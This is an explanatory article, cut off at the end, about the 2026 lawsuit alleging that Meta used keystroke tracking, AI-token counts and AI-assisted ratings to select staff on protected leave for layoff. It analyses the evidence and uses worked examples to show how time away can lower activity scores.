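# How keystroke and activity tracking allegedly penalised Meta staff on leave in the 2026 layoffs

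## The May 2026 layoffs and the lawsuit

In May 2026, Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, told about 8,000 employees, roughly a tenth of its workforce, that it was cutting their jobs. On 13 July, 26 of them sued the company in federal court in California. They alleged that Meta had used artificial intelligence to choose whom to lay off, and that the method had counted against people who had taken medical or family leave, or who were pregnant or disabled. According to Wiessner of Reuters, the case appears to be the first to challenge a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) discusses it alongside two earlier suits, against the software firms Workday and Eightfold AI, but those concern tools that screen job applicants. No court or arbitrator has publicly found that Meta scored people as the plaintiffs allege.

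According to HR Dive's summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Meta scored and ranked staff for layoff using internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, data on each person's use of AI tools, and performance ratings set partly by algorithms. They say that Meta did not adjust for time away, and that people who had taken leave therefore scored lower and lost their jobs disproportionately. Meta says that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

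Those two positions do not quite address the same question. A manager can make the final choice while looking at a ranking. Miami Herald's *Former employees accuse Meta of using AI to target workers on leave* points out that human sign-off would not answer a charge that managers relied on scores which penalised leave. It is therefore more useful to ask what information the managers had when they chose than whether AI or humans made the decision.

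### Leave, accommodation and proxies

Protected leave is time off that the law entitles a worker to take for illness, pregnancy, a new child or the care of a relative, and for which the employer may not penalise them. The main federal law, the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), gives eligible workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid, job-protected leave a year for most purposes. A reasonable accommodation is a change to a job or its conditions that lets a disabled or pregnant worker do the job, such as different hours or equipment. Time off can also be an accommodation, so someone recovering from surgery may have a claim to both protected leave and an accommodation.

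The plaintiffs' theory, as the Miami Herald explains it, is that ordinary productivity signals served as proxies, meaning measures that don't name a protected trait but are associated with it and carry its effect into a decision. No one in the case accuses Meta of feeding medical diagnoses into an algorithm. For example, if a company ranked two engineers by how much code each submitted between January and June, and one of them spent March to May at home with a newborn, the ranking would probably put the parent lower for a reason unrelated to how well she works, even though it doesn't include parenthood. The law firm Holland & Hart thinks the suit deserves employers' attention for this reason, even though the plaintiffs have so far proved nothing, and in *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* it asks employers to find out what their supposedly neutral metrics measure.

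### From the April memo to the July filing

Meta announced the cuts in April 2026. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, told staff in an internal memo that the company would lay off about 10% of employees and stop hiring for about 6,000 open roles, according to Audacy's *Meta sued for allegedly using AI in layoff decisions*. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs targeting employees* reports that the memo gave greater efficiency and the need to offset other investments as the reasons. In a passage reproduced by eDiscovery Today (2026), the plaintiffs put Meta's AI spending commitment for 2026 at $125 billion to $145 billion, more than double the 2025 figure. They add that Meta had just reported record revenue, which led employees to ask why it needed the cuts.

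Meta sent the layoff notices on 20 May. In the same restructuring, it moved some 7,000 other employees into AI-related roles and removed layers of management. State filings list 3,196 job cuts in the San Francisco Bay Area, 1,395 around Seattle and 1,160 in Manhattan, according to Disability Scoop's *Meta Accused Of Using AI To Target Workers With Disabilities For Layoff* (2026). Those three areas account for about seven in ten of the 8,000 layoffs.

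Employees who received layoff notices remained employed until their formal separation dates, which is why some reports call the plaintiffs "former" employees and others "current". Meta said in court filings, cited by Wiessner, that the people it was laying off lost access to its systems on 20 May and did no work for it afterwards, but stayed on the payroll. Formal separations would begin on 22 July for many of them and later in July or in August for the rest. When the suit was filed on 13 July, all 26 plaintiffs had received their notices but were still formally employed by Meta, as Ortutay and Olson (2026) confirm in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*. The first separations were nine days away, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were asking a judge to preserve their jobs, which would be impossible once those jobs had ended.

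### The 26 plaintiffs

The plaintiffs sued anonymously, as Doe 1 to Doe 26. They include engineers, managers, researchers and designers, and they live in California, Florida, Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania, Washington state and Washington, D.C. What they say they share is a recent history of leave or accommodation. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* sets out the test in full. Within the 24 months before the layoffs, each of them had done at least one of the following:

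- taken protected leave, asked for it or won approval for it;
- tried to take such leave and met with obstruction;
- requested or received a reasonable accommodation for a disability.

Ortutay and Olson put it more narrowly, writing that each plaintiff both took leave and requested or received an accommodation. The wider version is probably right, since one of the people they describe says a manager deterred him from taking leave.

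Half of the group had taken leave for family reasons. Ortutay and Olson count eight women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men who took parental leave, and one woman who took leave to care for a family member and later took bereavement leave. Others took medical leave.

The fact that all 26 had such a history shows little, because that history is what brought them together as plaintiffs, and they are only about one in 300 of the people Meta cut. Determining whether people with recent leave lost their jobs more often than comparable colleagues would require rates across the whole workforce, and the Miami Herald notes that the complaint does not include a full statistical analysis of selection rates. The plaintiffs do cite an earlier suit about age. Nicola Franché, a former employee who sued in March, alleged that workers over 50 were 2.5 times more likely than younger ones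 to lose their jobs in Meta's workforce reductions, according to Ynetnews' *Fired a day before her water broke*. Two years is also a long window. A leave that ended 20 months before the layoffs may have fallen outside any review period (the span of time over which an employer measures or rates someone's work) used in the decision.

The individual story that newspapers repeated most concerns a scientist who was on approved leave before giving birth when Meta told her it had eliminated her role. HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports her allegation that the company selected her one day before her water broke and two days before she had the baby. The timing is painful, but it is weak evidence about scoring. If her notice came on 20 May along with everyone else's, the company's schedule set the date. A score that fell because she was away, and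 then helped to put her on the layoff list, would support the claim that tracking penalised her for being on leave.

A second plaintiff says his manager warned him that taking leave would get him selected for the coming layoffs. He had disclosed a serious health condition and disability, which Meta's own provider had approved, and he says Meta offered him no accommodation. HCAMag describes what seems to be the same exchange in more detail. The manager allegedly said that a leave application "will definitely" lead to termination, then proposed a "win-win" in which the employee would drop the leave and receive a favourable performance letter. The manager allegedly refused to put any of this in writing, to "avoid a paper trail".

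If that happened, it is serious whatever software Meta was running. But it fits a little awkwardly with the plaintiffs' main contention that systems, not managers who knew the work, assembled the list. A manager who can say in advance who will be on the list sounds like someone with influence over it. The exchange as reported could also mean that he had only seen how the scoring treated absence and was passing that on.

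Two more accounts concern performance ratings. A manager says that Meta demoted him after one medical leave and selected him for layoff weeks into another. HCAMag reports that an employee's own review, apparently the same man's, recorded that the demotion "followed his return from medical leave". An engineer says his manager lowered his rating because of the "broken time" when an injury kept him from working. In both cases, the alleged link between absence and layoff is a person's judgement in a performance review, so neither man would need to show that Meta counted his keystrokes. Parts of the complaint could therefore succeed even if the keystroke allegation, which drew much of the attention, failed.

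### Why the suit asks only for temporary relief

The 26 did not ask the court to rule on whether Meta broke the law. Meta requires employees to sign an agreement that sends workplace disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker instead of a trial. Each employee must bring a claim individually, so the 26 get separate hearings even though their grievances about the layoff are much the same. Carlton Fields says these hearings are confidential. Black reported that by late July the plaintiffs had begun proceedings at the American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases.

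However, the lawsuit relies on an exception in the agreement. Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* reports that the plaintiffs argue the duty to arbitrate does not cover requests for temporary relief, meaning court orders that keep things as they are while the dispute is decided elsewhere. Wiessner notes that such exceptions are common but are usually used when someone is accused of stealing trade secrets or luring away clients or staff. Using one to halt the layoff of at-will employees, whom an employer can normally dismiss without giving a reason, is unusual.

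The lawyers first moved for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that stops an action until a judge can hear fuller argument. It would have barred Meta from dismissing the 26 workers or worsening their pay and benefits, and required it to keep all relevant data, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would preserve each worker's job and leave status until the dispute is decided. Alongside it, they sought an independent audit of how Meta chose whom to lay off and an order to preserve the data, models and documents behind the layoffs.

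The plaintiffs' lawyers told the press that the suit seeks only the status quo. It seeks slightly more than that, because an audit would produce information that nobody outside Meta has now. But the audit and the data order would both serve the arbitrations. Showing a disproportionate effect requires comparing many workers, both those Meta kept and those it let go, and a worker in a private hearing starts with little more than their own file. An arbitrator who takes up the case many months later can examine the scores and documents only if Meta still has them.

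The plaintiffs' lawyers argued for freezing the jobs on the separate ground that money paid later could not repair the damage. They listed the loss of employer-subsidised health cover during pregnancy, recovery from childbirth or medical treatment; leave that workers can use only within a set time; and unvested company shares, which workers do not yet own outright. "There's no do-over for bonding with a new baby," one of the lawyers, Barbara Cowan, told the judge. Four of the plaintiffs also hold work visas that Meta sponsors, and once their jobs end they have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country.

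Judge William Orrick refused the emergency order on 17 July, which let the separations go ahead. At a hearing on 24 August, he said that the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction either and that they could pursue the audit through arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

That leaves the central allegation to arbitration, which is closed to the public. A Reuters analysis carried by Euronext gives arbitration as one reason the widely predicted flood of lawsuits over AI at work has not arrived, because it can keep such claims from being tested in public. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer whom Black interviewed, expects the Meta claims to end in confidential agreements that would set little precedent even if the workers won. He also thinks arbitrators tend to favour companies that appear before them repeatedly.

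## What Meta is said to have recorded, and what those records measure

Most of the systems the plaintiffs name exist, and reporters had described several of them before anyone sued. But nobody has publicly shown that any of them produced a layoff score. The systems need to be considered separately because a keystroke log and a chatbot that drafts performance reviews would affect a layoff in different ways.

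### The Model Capability Initiative

The keystroke allegation relates to the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), software Meta announced in April 2026 that records how employees use their work computers. Its stated purpose was to train AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, it captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta's internal announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), gave dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts as examples of things AI models still handled badly.

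MCI covered employees in the United States and ran on certain applications and websites. These included Gmail and, according to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*, Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told worried staff that it might be best not to check personal email at work. When one asked how to opt out, he replied that there was no opt-out on a company laptop. Meta did not run MCI in Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and worker protections there.

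Meta scaled back the programme in June, by which time a petition against it had more than 1,500 signatures. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, sent a memo saying that staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Tolomia (2026), *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). On 22 June, Meta suspended MCI altogether because sensitive employee data had turned out to be accessible to everyone in the company (Stan (2026) gives the date in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). In mid-September, Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended and that Meta had indicated it would be optional if it returned.

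All of these concessions came after 20 May, when the layoff notices went out. While Meta was choosing whom to cut, most of its US staff had no known way to keep their activity out of MCI.

The plaintiffs describe a programme that sounds like MCI but collects more kinds of data. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) reports their claim that, from early 2026, Meta collected keystrokes, screen content, mouse activity, browser history, messages, emails and location data from company devices. They say an engineer, not a senior leader, announced it in a post that few people would have noticed, and that at least some teams saw no consent prompt. Parts of this list fit what reporters found, since logging keystrokes and taking screenshots while an employee uses Gmail will capture some email, but none of the reporting on MCI mentions location data.

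The dates make the keystroke theory hard to apply to some plaintiffs. Meta announced MCI and the layoffs in the same week of April, about four weeks before it sent the notices. Business Standard says that the programme began inside Meta's AI unit earlier in the year, so records for some teams may go back further. But the plaintiffs' leaves and requests fall anywhere within a 24-month period. MCI would have no record of a parental leave that ended in autumn 2025. Keystroke data could have counted against someone who took that leave only if Meta had an older log, which no reporter has described. The theory fits better for plaintiffs who were away in spring 2026, such as the scientist on leave before giving birth.

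### Why training data is not yet a layoff score

Meta said in April that it would not use MCI data in performance reviews. It also told the BBC that the data was "not used for any other purpose" than training, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The second assurance is stronger. Choosing people for layoff is not a performance review, so a company could consult keystroke records when drawing up a list without breaking the first promise, but it would break the second. Both statements predate the layoffs, though, and as of September Meta had not explained what it did with the data or whether it had trained a model on it.

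The same log can be used to train an AI agent or to score staff, but the two uses require different work. To train an agent, engineers typically pair what was on the screen with the action the person took next, and the model learns to predict the action. The person's identity hardly matters, so the engineers can discard the name. To score staff, they would have to keep an identifier on every record, add up the records for each person, and make the results available to the people planning the layoffs. Proof that Meta used the logs to train agents is therefore not proof that it used them to score staff. The plaintiffs themselves allege that Meta used the monitoring data to build AI tools, which agrees with the company's own account on this point.

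Evidence of the later steps would close the gap. It could be a table that links activity records to employee names, a column of scores, or a message in which someone planning the cuts mentions either.

The June data exposure does not establish that MCI data was used in performance reviews. Internal documentation seen by Reuters listed "people & performance data" among the affected records, along with private conversations and full prompts, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. The documentation did not explain that phrase, which is ambiguous. If a manager had a colleague's review open when MCI took a screenshot, performance data would have entered the training set. That would not support the plaintiffs' claim, which requires data to have moved from MCI into reviews.

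The exposure weakens one defence, because if the records were already open in May, a manager could have looked at them without any official scoring system. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told HR Brew that the company had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed anything, but the investigation was still under way at that point.

### Token counts and adoption labels

AI-token usage is the amount of text an employee sends to and receives from AI tools, counted in tokens, the small units that models process. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters and that a prompt of a sentence or two uses about 30 tokens, according to Fortune (2026). The plaintiffs say that Meta kept dashboards of each person's usage and used them in choosing whom to lay off.

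Meta had the data to count tokens per person. One employee, without being asked, used it to build a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked more than 85,000 colleagues, displayed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The leaderboard came down in April 2026, soon after The Information, a technology news site, wrote about it. It shows that at least one employee could access the data, but not that Meta officially ranked anyone.

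Senior people did approve of the idea behind it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. A manager who heard that might well treat low usage as a bad sign, whatever the formal rules. Staff at Amazon had a similar worry. Token use was not supposed to count in their reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers watched it anyway.

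The AI adoption labels are harder to confirm. According to the plaintiffs, as quoted by eDiscovery Today, Meta's dashboards sorted employees by how far they had adopted its AI tools, using categories such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled". The plaintiffs also list "AI-native" ratings among the inputs to the layoff selection. Neither their published allegations nor Meta's statements explain how employees earned each label.

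Reporters have found one of these phrases, "AI-native", used inside Meta with a different meaning. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, relays a Reuters investigation of Project OT, a reorganisation that Mark Zuckerberg and his deputies planned in January 2026. A presentation that Reuters obtained used the term for a team of three to five people doing what 10 to 20 had done before, not as a grade for an individual. Meta may have used it both ways, but so far only the plaintiffs describe it as a grade for individuals.

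Project OT also suggests a different explanation for how people lost their jobs. Gergely says that some teams lost 30–40% of their members, compared with about 10% across the company. Such uneven cuts suggest that leaders first decided which teams to shrink, so an employee's team may have mattered more than any personal score. Unless they cut a whole team, leaders would still have had to choose people within it, and they could have used a score to do so.

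### Metamate, second brains and performance reviews

Metamate is Meta's in-house chatbot, built on a large language model. It processes what employees type and the work material it draws on to answer. According to HCAMag's summary of the complaint, scores from Metamate were one of the inputs to the layoffs. Independent reporting describes a more limited use. *After 600 layoffs in AI unit, Meta turns to chatbot*, a People Matters article citing Business Insider, says Meta encouraged employees and managers to use Metamate to help write year-end self-assessments and peer reviews. A chatbot that drafts a review can influence how an employee comes across, and so perhaps their rating, without producing a score.

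Meta later made AI adoption a formal part of reviews, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*. Internal surveys had found that many engineers were not using AI tools consistently. The company introduced a game called "Level Up", in which staff earned badges for AI milestones. It also introduced an "AI Performance Assistant", which combined Metamate with Google's Gemini to help staff draft their reviews.

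This is probably the best-documented way AI use could have affected the layoffs, and it requires no secret algorithm. An employee who used AI little could get a lower rating, and *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Meta says past performance ratings were one of its selection criteria. The managers choosing in May would not have needed to open a token dashboard, because any effect of low AI use would already be in the ratings. Two facts would settle whether this happened: which review cycle first counted AI adoption, since ratings finalised earlier could not reflect it, and whether reviewers assessed what employees achieved with AI or how many tokens they used.

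The plaintiffs go further and allege "algorithmically assisted performance ranking and calibration", but outside reporting confirms only the drafting tools. In calibration, managers compare their ratings across teams so that the same grade means roughly the same thing everywhere. The algorithmic assistance could be anything from a spreadsheet sorted by rating to a model that proposes the order.

According to Sellers, the plaintiffs describe the "second brains" as agents trained on employees' own communications and documents. FindLaw adds that the agents supposedly use this material to replicate a worker's output. CTech, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes Second Brain as a more ordinary tool, built inside Meta on Claude, that indexes project documents so that employees can ask questions about them. Indexing stores a document in a form that software can search. It doesn't require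 training a model on the document or produce a rating of whoever wrote it. But a related agent, My Claw, runs on an employee's computer and can read chat, email and work files.

Of the alleged inputs, the second brains are the one whose connection to a layoff list is the least explained. The plaintiffs may mean that using one counted towards an adoption label, or that Meta had the agents summarise people's work. They may also mean that an agent able to imitate an engineer made that engineer look dispensable, which would be a claim about replacement rather than scoring.

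### How a log becomes a rank

Meta has published no scoring formula, and no public document shows that it had one. The steps below are the ones any company would take to turn activity data into an activity score, a number it treats as a measure of productivity.

1. **Events.** The monitoring software writes a line each time something happens, recording the time, the user, the application and the type of action. An hour of steady typing yields thousands of lines.
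2. **Time windows.** A program groups the lines into minutes, days or weeks. It might count a minute as active if it contains at least one event. An engineer who spends an hour working out a design on paper then shows no active minutes.
3. **Totals.** The program adds up each person's active minutes, keystrokes or tokens over the review period. Someone has to decide here whether to adjust for days when the person was not at work.
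4. **Weights.** Keystrokes and tokens come in different units, so the program converts each total into a distance from the group's average, usually in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the group's totals are spread). It multiplies each distance by a weight that reflects how much the company cares about that measure, and adds the results.
5. **Ranks.** The program sorts people by the sum, and someone draws a line.

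The fourth step is where a preference can start to look like a measurement. In an invented example, Ana made 400,000 keystrokes in a quarter and used 20 million tokens, while Ben made 200,000 keystrokes and used 60 million tokens. The averages for their group are 300,000 keystrokes and 40 million tokens, with standard deviations of 100,000 and 20 million. Ana is therefore one standard deviation above average on keystrokes and one below on tokens, and Ben is the reverse. If the company gives keystrokes a weight of 0.6 and tokens 0.4:

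Ana's score = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

Ben's score = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2

Ana ranks higher, but if the company swaps the weights, Ben does, though neither has worked any differently. A manager who sees only the final ranking cannot tell that it depended on the weights.

The example of Ana and Ben also shows a difficulty with the allegation. People who hand their work to AI agents type less and use more tokens, so the two measures tend to conflict. Bosworth told staff to expect a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. A keystroke score would penalise the employees who already worked this way. Meta may have used both measures anyway, since large companies often track things that conflict. But a company so keen on AI adoption had an obvious reason to prefer token counts or adoption labels to keystrokes, and the reporting also gives more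 support for those inputs.

### Whether the counts track good work

Platformer compares MCI to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of timing factory workers' movements so that managers could standardise and speed them up. Counting the items a warehouse worker picks in an hour comes close to measuring what the employer wants, but counting an engineer's keystrokes is a much less direct measure. The most valuable thing an engineer does in a month may be to delete a thousand lines of code or talk a team out of a bad project. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021), a widely used framework for measuring software work, similarly warns against judging developers by activity counts alone.

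According to the Claudeonomics figures, Meta's staff used 60 trillion AI tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* puts the top user at 281 billion, about 400 times the average. That is about 108,000 tokens a second over the whole month, far faster than anyone can read or write. Agents reach such totals because they reprocess long files and their own earlier output at every step, so the count mostly measures how much a person's software processed.

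It is also easy to inflate. The Decoder reports that some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers. A ranking of 85,000 people in different jobs also depends on the job as much as the person. Neither Zuckerberg nor Bosworth made the top 250, presumably because of the work executives do rather than their worth to the company.

Bosworth's engineer is weak evidence in the other direction. Bosworth chose one person he already considered his best and gave his impression of the gain without a comparison. The engineer may have been exceptional before he had any AI tools, and a company might well let its strongest people spend the most.

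Impressions of this kind have proved unreliable. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks, on software projects that the developers knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking the results.

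The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR reported in 2026 that developers had probably begun to gain speed from them, so the 19% is out of date as a measure of what AI does. The trial still shows that people who used AI heavily and felt more productive were wrong about their own output by a wide margin. But it compared having AI with not having it, so it did not test whether heavy users do better work than light users. To test that, Meta would have to compare the token counts of people in the same kind of job with ratings of their work by reviewers who had not seen the counts, and it has published no such comparison.

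Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the cybersecurity company ImmuniWeb, argues in ITPro's *Meta used a 'constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems' to target workers* that older HR software without AI is "quite primitive" and misses context. He gave the example of a delivery driver whose numbers drop because of extreme heat, a death in the family or a vehicle fault. A better system with more data could in principle connect the drop to its cause and avoid punishing the driver, but it would need a record of the cause and an instruction to allow for it. The plaintiffs allege that Meta's systems made no such allowance for leave.

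## How time away lowers an activity score

The plaintiffs allege that the layoff list drew on inputs including performance ratings, output metrics and AI-token consumption. They write that these "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone who is on protected leave "or whose output is reduced by a disability", in a sentence eDiscovery Today quotes in full. This is almost true by definition for tokens and keystrokes, since a person recovering from surgery at home sends no prompts. It is less true of performance ratings, because a manager can rate four months of work just as well as six.

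Even with tokens, days without activity lower a score only if its designer counts them. The plaintiffs allege that Meta counted them and, in a phrase quoted by Ortutay and Olson, "did not pause the system" to review people individually with their leave excluded. Meta denies that AI made the decisions. The arithmetic is the same at any company, so it can be worked through without knowing what Meta did.

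### A worked example

The people and numbers in this example are invented. A company reviews its staff over 26 weeks, or 130 working days. Carla produces 100 units a day, where a unit could be anything a computer can count. She takes 12 weeks (60 working days) of protected leave, the usual FMLA maximum. Dan also produces 100 units a day, and Erik produces 80. Neither takes leave.

Carla's total = 70 × 100 = 7,000

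Dan's total = 130 × 100 = 13,000

Erik's total = 130 × 80 = 10,400

A manager who sorts by total puts Carla last, although she gets through 25% more than Erik on days when both work. She would have dropped behind him after 27 working days away, a little over five weeks. She would have needed about 149 units a day to match his total in her 70 days at work, and about 186 to match Dan's.

Few companies would rank people on activity alone, so suppose that activity counts for 20 points out of 100 and a manager's assessment of results counts for the other 80. Dan's 13,000 units would earn all 20 activity points, and lower totals would earn proportionally fewer.

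| | Total units | Activity (of 20) | Assessment (of 80) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 7,000 | 10.8 | 62 | 72.8 |
| Dan | 13,000 | 20.0 | 62 | 82.0 |
| Erik | 10,400 | 16.0 | 60 | 76.0 |

Carla's leave lowered her score by about 9 points. If the company lays off everyone below 75, she loses her job and Erik keeps his, even though she had higher daily output and a better assessment from her manager. Her leave would make no difference if the cutoff were 65, because all three would keep their jobs, or if it were 85, because all three would lose them.

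The length of the review period matters as much as the weight. Over 260 days, Carla would have 20,000 units to Dan's 26,000 after the same leave, and she would lose 4.6 points instead of 9.2. If the period covered only the 60 days of her leave, she would have no units and lose all 20 points. This matters for the keystroke allegation because Meta announced its recording software only about four weeks before it sent the layoff notices. If a score used four weeks of records, someone on leave throughout would get zero, while someone who came back in March would lose nothing.

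A proportional scale also keeps the penalty for absence fairly small. Suppose the company instead measures each person's distance from the group's average in standard deviations, with an average of 13,000 units and a standard deviation of 1,500. Carla is then four standard deviations below average. With a weight of 0.2 on activity and 0.8 on the assessment, she would need an assessment one standard deviation above average to be average overall. An absence lowers the score more when team members have similar daily output, because the standard deviation is smaller.

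### Days away counted as zeros

Monitoring software typically records nothing on a day when nobody touches the laptop. How that affects a score depends on the formula. If a programmer divides Carla's 7,000 units by the 70 days that have records, her score is 100 a day, which is right. If the programmer divides by all 130 days, it is about 54. A plain total puts her at the same disadvantage, because blank days add nothing to it, just as zeros would. So a score can penalise leave "by design" even if the programmer never thought about leave.

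One plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score dropped after her leave because the system treated her time away as a gap instead of removing it from the measurement period, according to Holland & Hart. The plaintiffs also describe "Checkpoint" as an AI-assisted programme for assessing performance, with AI adoption as its primary metric. Finet, in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*, reports their claim that many employees' Checkpoint scores dropped dramatically after they returned from protected leave or vacation.

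If vacation also lowered scores, as alleged, a failure to allow for absence of any kind is a more likely explanation than hostility to people who take medical leave. Ten days' vacation takes less than 8% off a 130-day total, but half off a total for the last 20 working days. If employees' reports of a dramatic drop are accurate, Checkpoint may have looked only at recent weeks. Such a score would recover within about a month of the person's return, so the harm would depend heavily on when someone read it. Meta has not published the formula, so this is a guess based on an allegation.

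Another lawsuit alleges the same problem without any AI. The Employer Handbook's *The Protected-Leave Problem That May Be Hiding in Performance Metrics* describes a case brought by a senior manager in consulting, whose employer allegedly rated staff partly on utilization, meaning their billable hours divided by the standard hours they were expected to work. She alleges that the employer did not reduce the standard hours for paid time off, and that people taking short-term disability as part of maternity leave had to use five days of paid time off first. The details match those of Barela v. Deloitte Consulting, which Outsource Accelerator covers. A judge has let her claims go forward but has not decided whether they are true.

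Five days in the denominator is a small penalty, around 2% of a working year. Much of the damage she describes came later.

### Slow weeks and missed tools

According to the complaint in that case, employees returning from leave waited for new assignments and were less likely to get projects whose hours counted towards utilization. The company then compared them with peers who had worked the full year. The plaintiff says she generated $18.3 million in sales against a $5 million target in a year when she took six weeks of protected leave. A utilization figure would not reflect those sales because it counts hours.

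A slow return would also lower Carla's score. Suppose she works at half speed for her first 20 days back while she waits for a project and catches up on what changed. Her total falls from 7,000 to 6,000, or about 86 units for each of the 70 days she worked. She looks 14% less productive than Dan, even though the company has left out every day of her leave.

AI-adoption labels could make this effect last longer. A category such as "AI Native" presumably reflects habits that take time to form. Someone who was away for 12 weeks while her colleagues learned a new agent and earned badges for AI milestones would score lower even after she returned, until she had learned it too. Nobody has established how Meta assigned the labels, so this is only a possibility there.

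*Baby Bumps in the Road* (Healy and Heissel, 2024) offers better evidence that new parents miss training. It uses US Marine Corps personnel records from 2010 to 2019 to compare about 2,500 first-time mothers with women who had not had a child. The researchers matched each mother with up to five women of the same rank and length of service, assigned those women an imaginary date of childbirth, and followed both groups for two years. By the child's second birthday, the mothers had 0.83 fewer months of job-specific training than the comparison women, who had averaged 1.61 months since the comparison began. Supervisors usually decide which Marines go to training and when, so the gap is not simply the mothers' choice. But the mothers' training may have been declining before they became pregnant. The estimate shrinks when the researchers allow for that, and they advise caution about the training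 result.

### How the manager's rating comes in

A manager who sees a low activity score before writing a review may mark the person down because of it. If Carla's manager sees her 7,000 beside Dan's 13,000 and takes 5 points off her assessment, she loses 14 points instead of 9 for her leave, because the composite counts her absence twice. The manager may believe the assessment was independent of the activity score.

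Ratings also last longer than activity logs. By May 2026, logs from a leave in early 2025 might have been deleted or fallen outside the review period, but a rating from that time would still be on file. Meta says past performance ratings were one of its selection criteria. For plaintiffs whose leave ended long before the layoffs, an old rating is therefore a more plausible link between the leave and the layoff than any keystroke count.

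Managers can mark someone down for being away without consulting a score, and most of the research is about this. In *Left behind*, Judiesch and Lyness (1999) examined 11,815 managers at a financial services organisation. People who had taken leave got significantly lower performance ratings only if the leave fell in the year under evaluation. This pattern fits better with bosses comparing part of a year's work with a full year's than with a lasting prejudice against people who take leave. However, leave-takers had fewer promotions and smaller raises afterwards, whatever the reason for the leave and whether they were men or women. The study could not randomly assign leave, so some of the difference may reflect existing differences between people who took leave and those who did not.

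Experiments do assign leave, at least on paper, and their results are mixed. *Who is a Good Organizational Citizen*, by Wayne and Cordeiro, summarises the early ones. Allen, Russell and Rush (1994) asked people to evaluate a mock personnel file, and found that parental leave made no difference to the rewards they recommended for a high performer. Allen and Russell (1999) did find a penalty, but only for men. Hideg, Krstić and colleagues (2024), in *Agency Penalties From Taking Parental Leave for Women in Men-Dominated Occupations*, combined Australian survey data with two experiments, one of which compared women who had taken 12 months of leave with women who had taken one month. They report that longer leave hurt women in occupations dominated by men, but not in those dominated by women, on measures that included income, recommended salary, hireability and leadership effectiveness. They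 attribute this to long leave making a woman seem less ambitious and less dedicated to her work.

These experiments can't detect the effect of counting days away as zeros, because the researchers write the file themselves and the raters never have to work out someone's performance from a half-empty log. A null result like the one from 1994 therefore offers some reassurance about raters' attitudes, but not about whether a formula penalises time away.

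The Marine Corps study separates the two better. Supervisors still rate Marines who are on leave, but are supposed to judge only the time between the previous evaluation and the start of the leave. If supervisors follow this rule, leave days cannot count as zeros. Yet Healy and Heissel found that mothers' ratings were 0.17 standard deviations below the expected level one month after the birth and 0.18 below at one year. At two years the gap was 0.07, small enough to be due to chance. A drop of 0.18 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd, which is mild compared with Carla's penalty under a raw total.

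The length of leave did not seem to matter much either. Depending on when they gave birth, the mothers were eligible for six weeks of leave, 18 weeks, or six weeks plus 12 more to use flexibly after returning. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between these groups in how much parenthood affected their work outcomes. If missing days were the main cause, longer leaves should have done more harm.

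It is unclear what lowered the ratings. The mothers may have been exhausted or still recovering, or their supervisors may have thought less of them. The researchers say that supervisor ratings cannot separate a change in performance from a change in how supervisors see it. Marines also do more physical work than software engineers, so recovery from childbirth probably affects their ratings more. Still, a company could remove every leave day from its formula and find that new mothers' ratings dip anyway. So a dip in the ratings of Meta staff who took leave would not by itself prove that Meta counted their leave as zeros.

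### Low scores without any leave

Disability and pregnancy can lower the score of someone who never misses a day by reducing the number of units the system records for each day at work.

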